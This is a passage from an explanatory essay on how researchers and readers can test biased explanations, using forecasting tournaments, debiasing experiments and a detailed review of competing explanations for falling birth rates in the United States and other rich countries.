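Their conclusions don't cover women in less secure academic jobs or those who left before applying for a permanent-track post. The method also takes a lot of effort. Ceci told PsyPost that he and Williams had moved on from the subject after "five years struggling with this" and deserved a break.

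Researchers with opposing views may keep them even after a test that both sides agreed on. In 2025 a consortium called Cogitate published a test of two leading theories of consciousness. Supporters of both had settled the predictions in advance, and other laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people. Some of the results went against each theory. Supporters on both sides gave reasons why those results might not be decisive, and neither side gave up its theory.

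People who agree to collaborate are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse, so the method may work least often where it would be most useful. A joint paper can also be wrong in ways that suit both sides. If Ruth and Martin worked together on births, they might agree on how much to blame cost and culture without either thinking of phones.

A looser approach is to gather many researchers and find out which claims they will all endorse. Capraro, Globig and colleagues did this for the dispute about teenagers in *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*. Its many contributors include both Rausch and Dylan Selterman, whom Haidt lists among the sceptics in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*. Such a statement can show where the two sides agree, but it isn't a new test of anything they disagree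 about.

### Forecasting as a test

Explaining a trend after it has happened is easy, partly because the explainer can fit the account to figures that are already known. Someone forecasting next year's figures can't do that.

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested how well social scientists could predict social trends. In the first tournament, 86 teams received past figures for measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of posts on social media. They submitted 359 preregistered forecasts, each covering the next twelve months. In a second tournament, teams could update their forecasts with newer data, and 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

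The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple methods that use no theory. Suppose a measure was 50, 52, 51, 53 and 54 over the last five months.

| Method | What it does | Forecast for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | Averages the past | 52 |
| Random walk | Repeats the latest figure | 54 |
| Linear regression | Extends the straight line that fits best | 54.7 |

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. These comparisons don't show that, say, adding another discipline would improve a team, because more careful researchers may have formed the mixed teams.

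An explanation can be right even if a forecast based on it is wrong. Suppose Ruth believes that expensive child care lowers births, and forecasts a rise because the government has promised to halve the fees. If parliament drops the plan and births fall again, she was wrong about parliament but may still be right about child care. The forecasts in the first tournament also covered a year that began in May 2020, when the pandemic made past patterns an unreliable guide. A correct explanation of a twenty-year trend might be almost useless for predicting the next twelve months.

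An accurate forecast can be weak evidence for the explanation behind it. If births have fallen for fifteen years, people who blame rents, phones or feminism will all forecast another fall, and so will anyone who just extends the trend.

Ruth could do better with a conditional forecast, for example that if one region halves its fees and its neighbour doesn't, births in the first will be 3 per cent higher within three years. If parliament drops the plan, the forecast lapses. If the region halves its fees and births don't rise, she can't use several of the defences that Tetlock's experts used, such as claiming to have been wrong only about the timing.

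The tournament's clearest lesson is that if social scientists can't predict a measure better than someone who repeats last month's figure, they don't understand its short-term movements well and should be cautious about explaining last year's changes.

### What a reader can do

Most readers can't preregister a study or find an opponent to work with, but psychologists have tested a few simpler techniques. In 1984 Lord and Lepper, with Elizabeth Preston, followed up their 1979 experiment on the death penalty. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible when reading studies, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Those asked to be fair were about as biased as people given no special instructions. Those who considered the opposite showed no clear bias, and reading the studies did not make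 their views more extreme.

This suggests that good intentions don't help much unless people know what to do differently. A reader could check her judgment of a study that attributes falling births to the price of child care by imagining that the same study, with the same towns and survey, had found no link. If she would then have objected that the survey was too small, the same objection applies to the actual finding.

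The evidence for the technique again relies on participants' own reports of how far their views had changed, and a similar instruction did not measurably reduce partisan credit and blame in Graham and Singh's experiment. A reader who followed the technique to the letter might also trust surprising studies too much, because a result that contradicts a lot of good earlier evidence deserves some extra doubt.

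Imagining too many alternative outcomes can also increase hindsight bias. In 2002 the psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker used Fischhoff's story of the British and the Gurkhas to test whether imagining other outcomes would reduce the bias. People who had to think of ten ways the war could have ended differently showed more of it than people who had to think of two, apparently because thinking of ten was so difficult that the real outcome began to look inevitable. One or two good alternatives are probably enough.

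More evidence supports training in forecasting. In tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a probability course that took less than an hour. The course included advice to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. In each of the four years, the trained volunteers' forecasts were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers.

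Those volunteers forecast events such as elections and wars, and usually learned within months whether they were right. Someone explaining a fall in births may wait decades to find out, so the training might help them less.

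## Falling birth rates: the rival explanations tested

The popular explanations for the fall in births can be tested now, because they differ on when births should have fallen, in which countries and among which women. Researchers have checked many of these predictions.

### How far births have fallen

In the United States there were about 69 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2007 and 53.1 in 2025, a fall of 23 per cent, according to the federal statisticians Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*. The total fertility rate comes from the same records. The 2025 birth rates for the separate age groups add up to 314.8 per 1,000 women, and a woman spends five years in each group, so the total is

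314.8 × 5 = 1,574

births per 1,000 women, or the 1.57 each that people usually quote. In 2007 it was 2.12, according to Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2021), in *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates Since the Great Recession*. All of the difference comes from women under 30.

| Age | Births per 1,000 women, 2007 | Births per 1,000 women, 2025 | Effect on the total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|---|
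| 15–19 | 41.5 | 11.7 | −0.15 |
| 20–24 | 105.4 | 52.2 | −0.27 |
| 25–29 | 118.1 | 85.6 | −0.16 |

These effects add up to slightly more than the whole fall of 0.55, because women over 35 now have a few more births than women of that age did in 2007. Teenagers account for over a quarter of the fall. The demographer Karen Benjamin Guzzo, quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, says Americans spent "decades and lots of money" discouraging early childbearing. Anyone who treats the whole decline as a loss is therefore including teenage births that most people wanted to prevent.

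Many other rich countries have lower fertility rates. In 2025 the rate was 1.39 in England and Wales (ONS, *Births in England and Wales*, 2026), 1.32 in Germany (Statement, *German Fertility Rate Falls to Lowest Level Since 2006*, 2026) and 1.14 in Japan, after ten yearly falls in a row (Dawn, *Japan’s fertility rate falls again to record low*, 2026). South Korea's rate rose for the second year running, but only to 0.8 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026).

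The declines began at different times. American births began falling after 2007. French births have been falling for about 15 years, according to *Births in 2025* (Thélot, 2026). The British birth rate has fallen since 2012, according to *Bye bye baby* (McCurdy, 2026), a report for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank that studies living standards.

### Fewer children or later ones

The yearly rate can drop merely because women have their children later. Suppose every woman has two children, both at once, and the age at which women have them rises from 27 in 2010 to 28 in 2020. The mothers of 2010 were born in 1983 and the mothers of 2020 in 1992, so only nine years' worth of women have had their children over ten years. The yearly rate therefore averages 1.8, although completed family size, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, is still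 2.

In France, each generation born after the Second World War had fewer children by age 30 than the one before, but Thélot reports that every generation born up to 1985 has still reached about two children per woman or is on course to. Women born later will probably have fewer. In Britain, women born in the 1970s put off having children and later caught up, but many women born in the 1950s who also delayed never caught up.

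Kearney and colleagues counted how many children women in the United States had had by each age. The counts were almost the same for women born in different years between 1968 and 1982. Women born between 1983 and 1987 had fewer children throughout their twenties and thirties, and those born in the next ten years are further behind. In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, Kearney and Levine (2026) find it hard to imagine that these women will close the gap.

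The 2025 figures support the view that women are having fewer children, not just having them later. Women now aged 30 to 34 had unusually few children in their twenties, so if they had only been waiting, they should now be having many more than women of that age did in 2007. Instead, their birth rate is 96.2 per 1,000, still slightly below the 2007 level. They may catch up a little in their late thirties.

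### What each explanation predicts

| Proposed cause | Who often favours it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising children | Progressives | Births fall most where costs rise most, and less in countries that help parents |
| Housing | Housing advocates | Births fall where rents rise, and among renters more than owners |
| Women's careers | Conservatives who regret the change, and liberals who welcome it | Births fall most where women's pay catches up with men's |
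| Later marriage | Conservatives | Fewer women marry, but married women have as many children as before |
| Less religion | Religious conservatives | Births fall most where faith has declined most |
| Contraception | Public health researchers | Unplanned births fall, especially among teenagers |
| Phones | Critics of social media, on left and right | Births fall when and where smartphones arrive |
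| Changed priorities | Some economists and cultural conservatives | Each generation has fewer children from the start, and money makes little difference |

In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) say that an explanation of the American decline must meet three conditions. The cause must be large enough to lower births by about a fifth, have changed markedly around 2007, and have affected nearly every group of women. The second condition is too strict for causes that work through upbringing. A woman who turned 22 in 2007 grew up in the 1990s, and whatever shaped her plans may have happened then.

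Changes in the makeup of the population can't explain the fall. Kearney and colleagues divided women into 63 groups by age, education and race. If each group had kept its 2007 birth rate, changes in the sizes of the groups would have raised the national rate by 2.6 births per 1,000 women by 2019, but the actual rate fell by 10.8.

The calculation did not include marriage, but its effect can be roughly estimated. The share of women of childbearing age who were unmarried rose from 58.2 per cent in 2007 to 63 per cent in 2018. If married women have about 40 more births per 1,000 than unmarried women, this shift would have lowered the overall rate by 0.048 × 40, or about 2 births per 1,000, which is under a fifth of the decline. Birth rates also fell among married women, which the marriage explanation doesn't predict.

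### Comparing the states

The recession of 2007 to 2009 fits the start of the decline. Kearney and colleagues used the usual link between unemployment and births to calculate that births should have fallen by 3.5 per cent between 2008 and 2011. They fell by 7.2 per cent, so the recession explains about half of the early drop. Births also kept falling through the recovery.

Next they examined ten factors that differ between states and over time, including unemployment, the minimum wage, welfare benefits, abortion restrictions and insurance cover for contraception. Together these accounted for about 6 per cent of the decline between 2007 and 2018. They then looked at six slower changes, comparing the years just before the recession with the late 2010s.

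| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually active women using implants, coils and similar long-acting contraception | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| Yearly spending on child care by families who pay for it | $5,020 | $7,190 |
| Monthly rent for a flat with two or three bedrooms | $930 | $1,060 |
| Women's pay as a share of men's | 80% | 84% |
| Student debt per person | $2,500 | $5,400 |
| People who say religion is at least somewhat important to them | 83% | 78% |

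All six changed in the direction that should lower births, according to the people who blame them. But births did not fall further in the states where the six changed most. Births even fell slightly less in the states where religion changed most.

This is good evidence against an explanation such as "births fell because rents went up in expensive states". It is weaker evidence against causes that affected every state at once, because comparing states cancels these out, as comparing colleges did for Facebook. The measures are also crude. Spending on child care covers only families who pay for it, so it omits couples who decided against a child because of the price.

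A separate check is whether each proposed cause changed enough to explain the fall in births. If religious women have 50 per cent more births than other women, a fall from 83 to 78 per cent in the share who are religious would lower births by less than 2 per cent. The real effect could be larger if faith faded faster among the young, or among people who still call religion important.

The growth in women's employment also fits the timing poorly. American women moved into paid work in large numbers well before 2007, while the birth rate was fairly steady. Rich countries with more women in work used to have fewer births, but Kearney and Levine report that this is no longer true. They suggest that most women now expect to work, and that birth rates now depend on how hard it is to combine a job with children. In some countries women's hours of paid work have grown faster than men's share of the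 child care.

Contraception explains the fall in births better among teenagers. The national comparison of states found no link between long-acting methods and total births, but a Colorado programme that made these methods easier to get did lower births among teenagers and poorer women. Teenage births had been falling since 1991, though, so better contraception may have continued that decline without causing the more recent one among women in their twenties.

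The medical difficulties that Bradley and colleagues stress should affect older women most, yet births fell most among teenagers and women in their early twenties. These difficulties may well be limiting the rise in births among women in their late thirties.

### What money can do

If high costs caused the decline, generous help for parents should have prevented it or should reverse it. The Nordic countries offer such help, yet in 2018, according to Kearney and colleagues, the total fertility rate was 1.76 in Sweden, 1.56 in Norway and 1.41 in Finland, against 1.73 in the United States. Hungary offers tax exemptions, interest-free loans and subsidised housing, but its rate is only 1.31, according to IntelliNews' *The baby bust*. Supporters of these policies can reply that births would have been even lower without them, and comparisons of whole countries can't rule that out.

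Studies of particular policies are more informative. A review of about two dozen of them, cited by Kearney and Levine, found that payments worth 10 per cent of a household's budget raise births by between 0.5 and 4.1 per cent. At that rate, paying a typical American household about $8,500 a year would raise the fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69 at most. Extensions of paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria had no effect on completed family size. Spending on child care looks a little more effective, since countries that spend more on it have more births, but the estimates imply that raising the American rate from 1.62 to 1.64 would cost $280 billion.

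The same estimates give an idea of how much rising costs could have lowered births. Between the two periods, yearly spending on child care rose by about $2,200 and rent by about $1,500, together about 4 per cent of a household income of $85,000. At the top of the review's range, a change of that size would lower births by less than 2 per cent. This assumes that a cost deters people about as much as an equal payment encourages them. It also applies the average response to everyone, though a couple who can't afford to leave their parents' homes may react much more strongly.

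Housing deserves more attention than rents alone would suggest. In the 2000s, a $10,000 rise in American house prices was associated with 5 per cent more births among owners and 2.4 per cent fewer among non-owners. On that pattern, falling prices after 2007 should have raised births among young adults who did not own homes, but their births fell. Owning a home may matter more than its price. *New Paper Explores Complex Factors Behind Declining Fertility*, from the Institute for Family Studies, points out that homeownership among young adults declined with the recession.

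The best evidence on housing comes from Brazil, where a lottery decided who got housing credit. People who won in their twenties ended up with more children than people who won in their thirties. Because the winners were chosen at random, a stronger wish for children can't explain the difference. The study shows that access to a home can affect family size, but it doesn't show how much of the American or British decline is due to housing.

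McCurdy makes the strongest case for housing as an explanation in Britain. The share of women aged 25 to 29 without a degree who had no children rose from 33 per cent in 2011 to 54 per cent in 2023. Over the past 25 years, the share of non-graduates of about this age who rent privately or live with their parents has roughly doubled, and they have become less likely to live with a partner. McCurdy suggests that constraints now matter more than they did when graduates led the move to later parenthood.

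Some of the link must run the other way, because couples who are expecting a baby often move out of their parents' homes. The American pattern is also different. Between 2007 and 2019 birth rates fell among women with four-year degrees and among those who had not finished high school, but stayed fairly steady among women in between. If a shortage of money were the main cause in both countries, birth rates should have fallen least among American graduates.

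### Did the iPhone do it?

Until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which covered some counties and not others. Myers and Hooper used this as a natural experiment, comparing 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached over 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it reached under 10 per cent.

| Change in birth rate during the AT&T years | Little or no coverage | Nearly full coverage |
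|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | −13.8% | −26.0% |
| Women in their twenties | −10.0% | −14.6% |
| Women in their thirties | +3.8% | −1.2% |

The covered counties were far more urban, so Myers and Hooper gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled them. The gap for teenagers shrank from about 12 points to between 4.5 and 8 per cent, depending on the method. For women aged 20 to 24, the effect was between 3.2 and 6.6 per cent. They conclude that the iPhone explains 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in births between 2007 and 2011.

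The demographer Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, is unconvinced that it did. AT&T built its network where customers were numerous and well off, and the housing crash hit many of the same places. She also notes that one of the two methods rests on the equivalent of only 77 comparison counties. She suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts things the iPhone could not have caused, such as foreclosures. Myers and Hooper ran a similar check and found no such fall in births where the rival networks Verizon and Sprint had good coverage. That is reassuring as long as those networks covered the same sort of places as AT&T.

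The size of the effect is harder to believe. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) calculates that about 5.5 per cent of American adults had an iPhone in 2010. Dowd puts ownership among people aged 20 to 24 at 12 or 13 per cent in 2011. Even at that higher figure, iPhone owners would need to have had between a quarter and a half fewer children to produce the estimated effect. The effect on owners could be smaller only if their phones also affected friends who had none. That is possible, since going out is less fun when some friends stay at home, but nobody has measured it. Myers and Hooper also found no effect among Black women, which is odd if phones reduce births by changing how young people socialise.

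The rate had fallen by about 6 births per 1,000 women by 2011 and by about 16 by 2025, so even if the estimate is right, half of the early fall is about a fifth of the whole. Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026) notes that the study's design can't show whether phones prevented births or only postponed them.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. Myers and Hooper cite a study that found a downward break in teenage birth rates around 2007 in 128 countries, which few local causes could explain. But the iPhone went on sale in Britain in 2007, and the British total fertility rate didn't start falling until 2012. Phones became far more absorbing after 2011, when Instagram and its rivals spread, so they could have had a bigger effect later. This design can't detect that effect because by then nearly every county had phones, leaving no group without them for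 comparison.

### Shifting priorities

After finding no cause in the state figures, Kearney, Levine and Pardue proposed that recent generations of women have "shifting priorities", meaning a mix of weaker preferences for children, higher hopes for other parts of life and more demanding ideas of what parents must do. They said this was speculation. Kearney and Levine later applied the idea to rich countries in general.

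A shift in priorities fits several facts that contradict the other explanations. It could affect nearly every group and many countries, and it would explain why cash and paid leave do so little to raise birth rates. Kearney and Levine cite a 2023 survey in which 71 per cent of Americans said that a career they enjoy is very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26 per cent said the same of having children.

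Explaining falling birth rates by a shift in priorities may only redescribe the trend. If the main evidence that women give children a lower priority is that they have fewer of them, then "births fell because priorities shifted" adds little to "births fell". The explanation needs evidence other than births that priorities changed, and that they changed early enough to have caused the fall.

The share of American women aged 20 to 44 who call work very important rose from 32 per cent in the late 2000s to 47 per cent a decade later. But the survey of what makes a fulfilling life covers only one year, so it can't show a shift. The number of children that American women said they intended to have fell from 2.26 in 2006–2010 to 2.16 in 2013–2017. Taken at face value, that drop of 0.10 accounts for about a quarter of the 0.39 fall in the total fertility rate between 2007 and 2018.

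The desire for children also fell too late to have started the decline in births. Bradley and colleagues found that it had fallen sharply only in the youngest generation, Generation Z, whose oldest members turned 20 in about 2017. By then the birth rate had been falling for ten years. Weaker desire may help to explain the latest figures, such as the 6 per cent drop among women aged 20 to 24 in 2025 that NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports.

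Kearney and Levine can answer that their explanation was never only about the wish for children. A woman may want two children as much as her mother did, but also want a career, free time and close involvement in each child's upbringing. When these conflict, she may have one child or none and still say two would be ideal. They also have evidence that social influences affect births in ways that budgets can't explain. Brazilian soap operas about small families lowered births, and workers whose colleagues have fewer children go on to have fewer themselves.

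The argument that birth rates fell because of differences between generations, rather than changes in the times, is less secure. Women born after 1982 do have fewer children at each age, but a change in 2007 that affected only young women would produce the same graph. As with the invented table of birth rates by age, no chart can show which explanation is right.

The breadth of the idea has also let readers find their own view in it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Research Debunks Myth That Economic Factors Are Driving Falling Birth Rates* took the 2021 paper to mean that culture, not the economy, was the cause. But Kearney and Levine's own list includes "evolving economic opportunities and constraints", and a progressive could point to their passages on how jobs clash with motherhood and how little child care some fathers do. The same institute has also published evidence for an economic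 cause in *Inflation and Fertility in the United States*, which argues that unexpected price rises affect decisions about children.

### The reasons people give

In the 2025 American Family Survey, 48 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans cited a lack of money as a reason for limiting the size of their own families. This ten-point difference is small compared with the disagreement between progressive and conservative commentators over how much cost matters.

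In a 2018 survey for the New York Times, people who had fewer children than they had planned most often blamed the cost of child care, the cost of children generally and worries about their finances. People who did not want children, or weren't sure, most often said they wanted more leisure. McCurdy reports that the most common reason among English 32-year-olds, given by two-fifths, was "I do not feel ready yet". About a third said they had no suitable partner, and roughly three in ten women and a quarter of men mentioned money.

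These answers are evidence about people's lives, but they don't directly show why births fell. A reason that stayed the same, like the lack of paid leave, can't explain a change by itself. Suppose that in 1995 four in ten parents said they had stopped at three children because of money, and that in 2025 four in ten say they stopped at one for the same reason. Money is as common a reason as before, but people feel they can afford fewer children. The cause might be higher prices or the belief that every child needs a bedroom and a university fund.

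Survey answers can also leave out a cause. If phones keep young people at home, a woman who has met nobody will truthfully say that she has no suitable partner. Few surveys repeat the same question over many years, and Kearney and colleagues could not find an earlier version of the 2018 survey.

The gap between how many children people want and how many they have needs similar care. McCurdy reports that British women aged 40 to 54 had on average 0.7 fewer children than their ideal in the early 2020s, up from 0.3 in 2011, and says that ideals haven't changed. Most of those women had their children before the decline began or in its early years, so the figures can't show what women now in their twenties want. The two figures also come from different surveys. It is more telling that, among 32-year-olds, those in the poorest quarter were about twice as likely as those in the richest to say they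 intended never to have children.

### Which explanations have lost ground

Among explanations that suit the left, evidence has most weakened the claim that births fell because the United States lacks paid leave and cheap child care. Births also fell in countries that have both, and paid leave doesn't seem to increase family size. Rising rents also explain the decline poorly, at least as its main cause.

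Explanations that suit the right have failed some of the same tests. A conservative who cites the comparison of states as evidence against child care subsidies also has to accept that it found no link between falling birth rates and religion or women's pay. Later marriage probably explains part of the decline, but it does not explain the fall in birth rates among married women. The recession, which fits neither side's views in particular, explains the start of the decline much better than the rest of it.

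Several explanations remain open. Phones may have mattered a good deal after 2011. The difficulty of getting a first home, rising standards of parenting, and a change in what young adults want from life may have mattered too. These factors could also depend on one another, for example if social media raised the standard that parents think they must meet.

South Korea may offer a test. Births there have risen since 2024, and BusinessWorld's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* credits government policies and a recovery from the pandemic. Marriages rose 14.8 per cent in 2024 and 8.1 per cent in 2025. If couples were only holding weddings the pandemic had delayed, births should fall back within a few years. If the rise lasts, people who thought money could not raise a birth rate will have to explain it, and so will those who blame phones, since South Koreans still use them.
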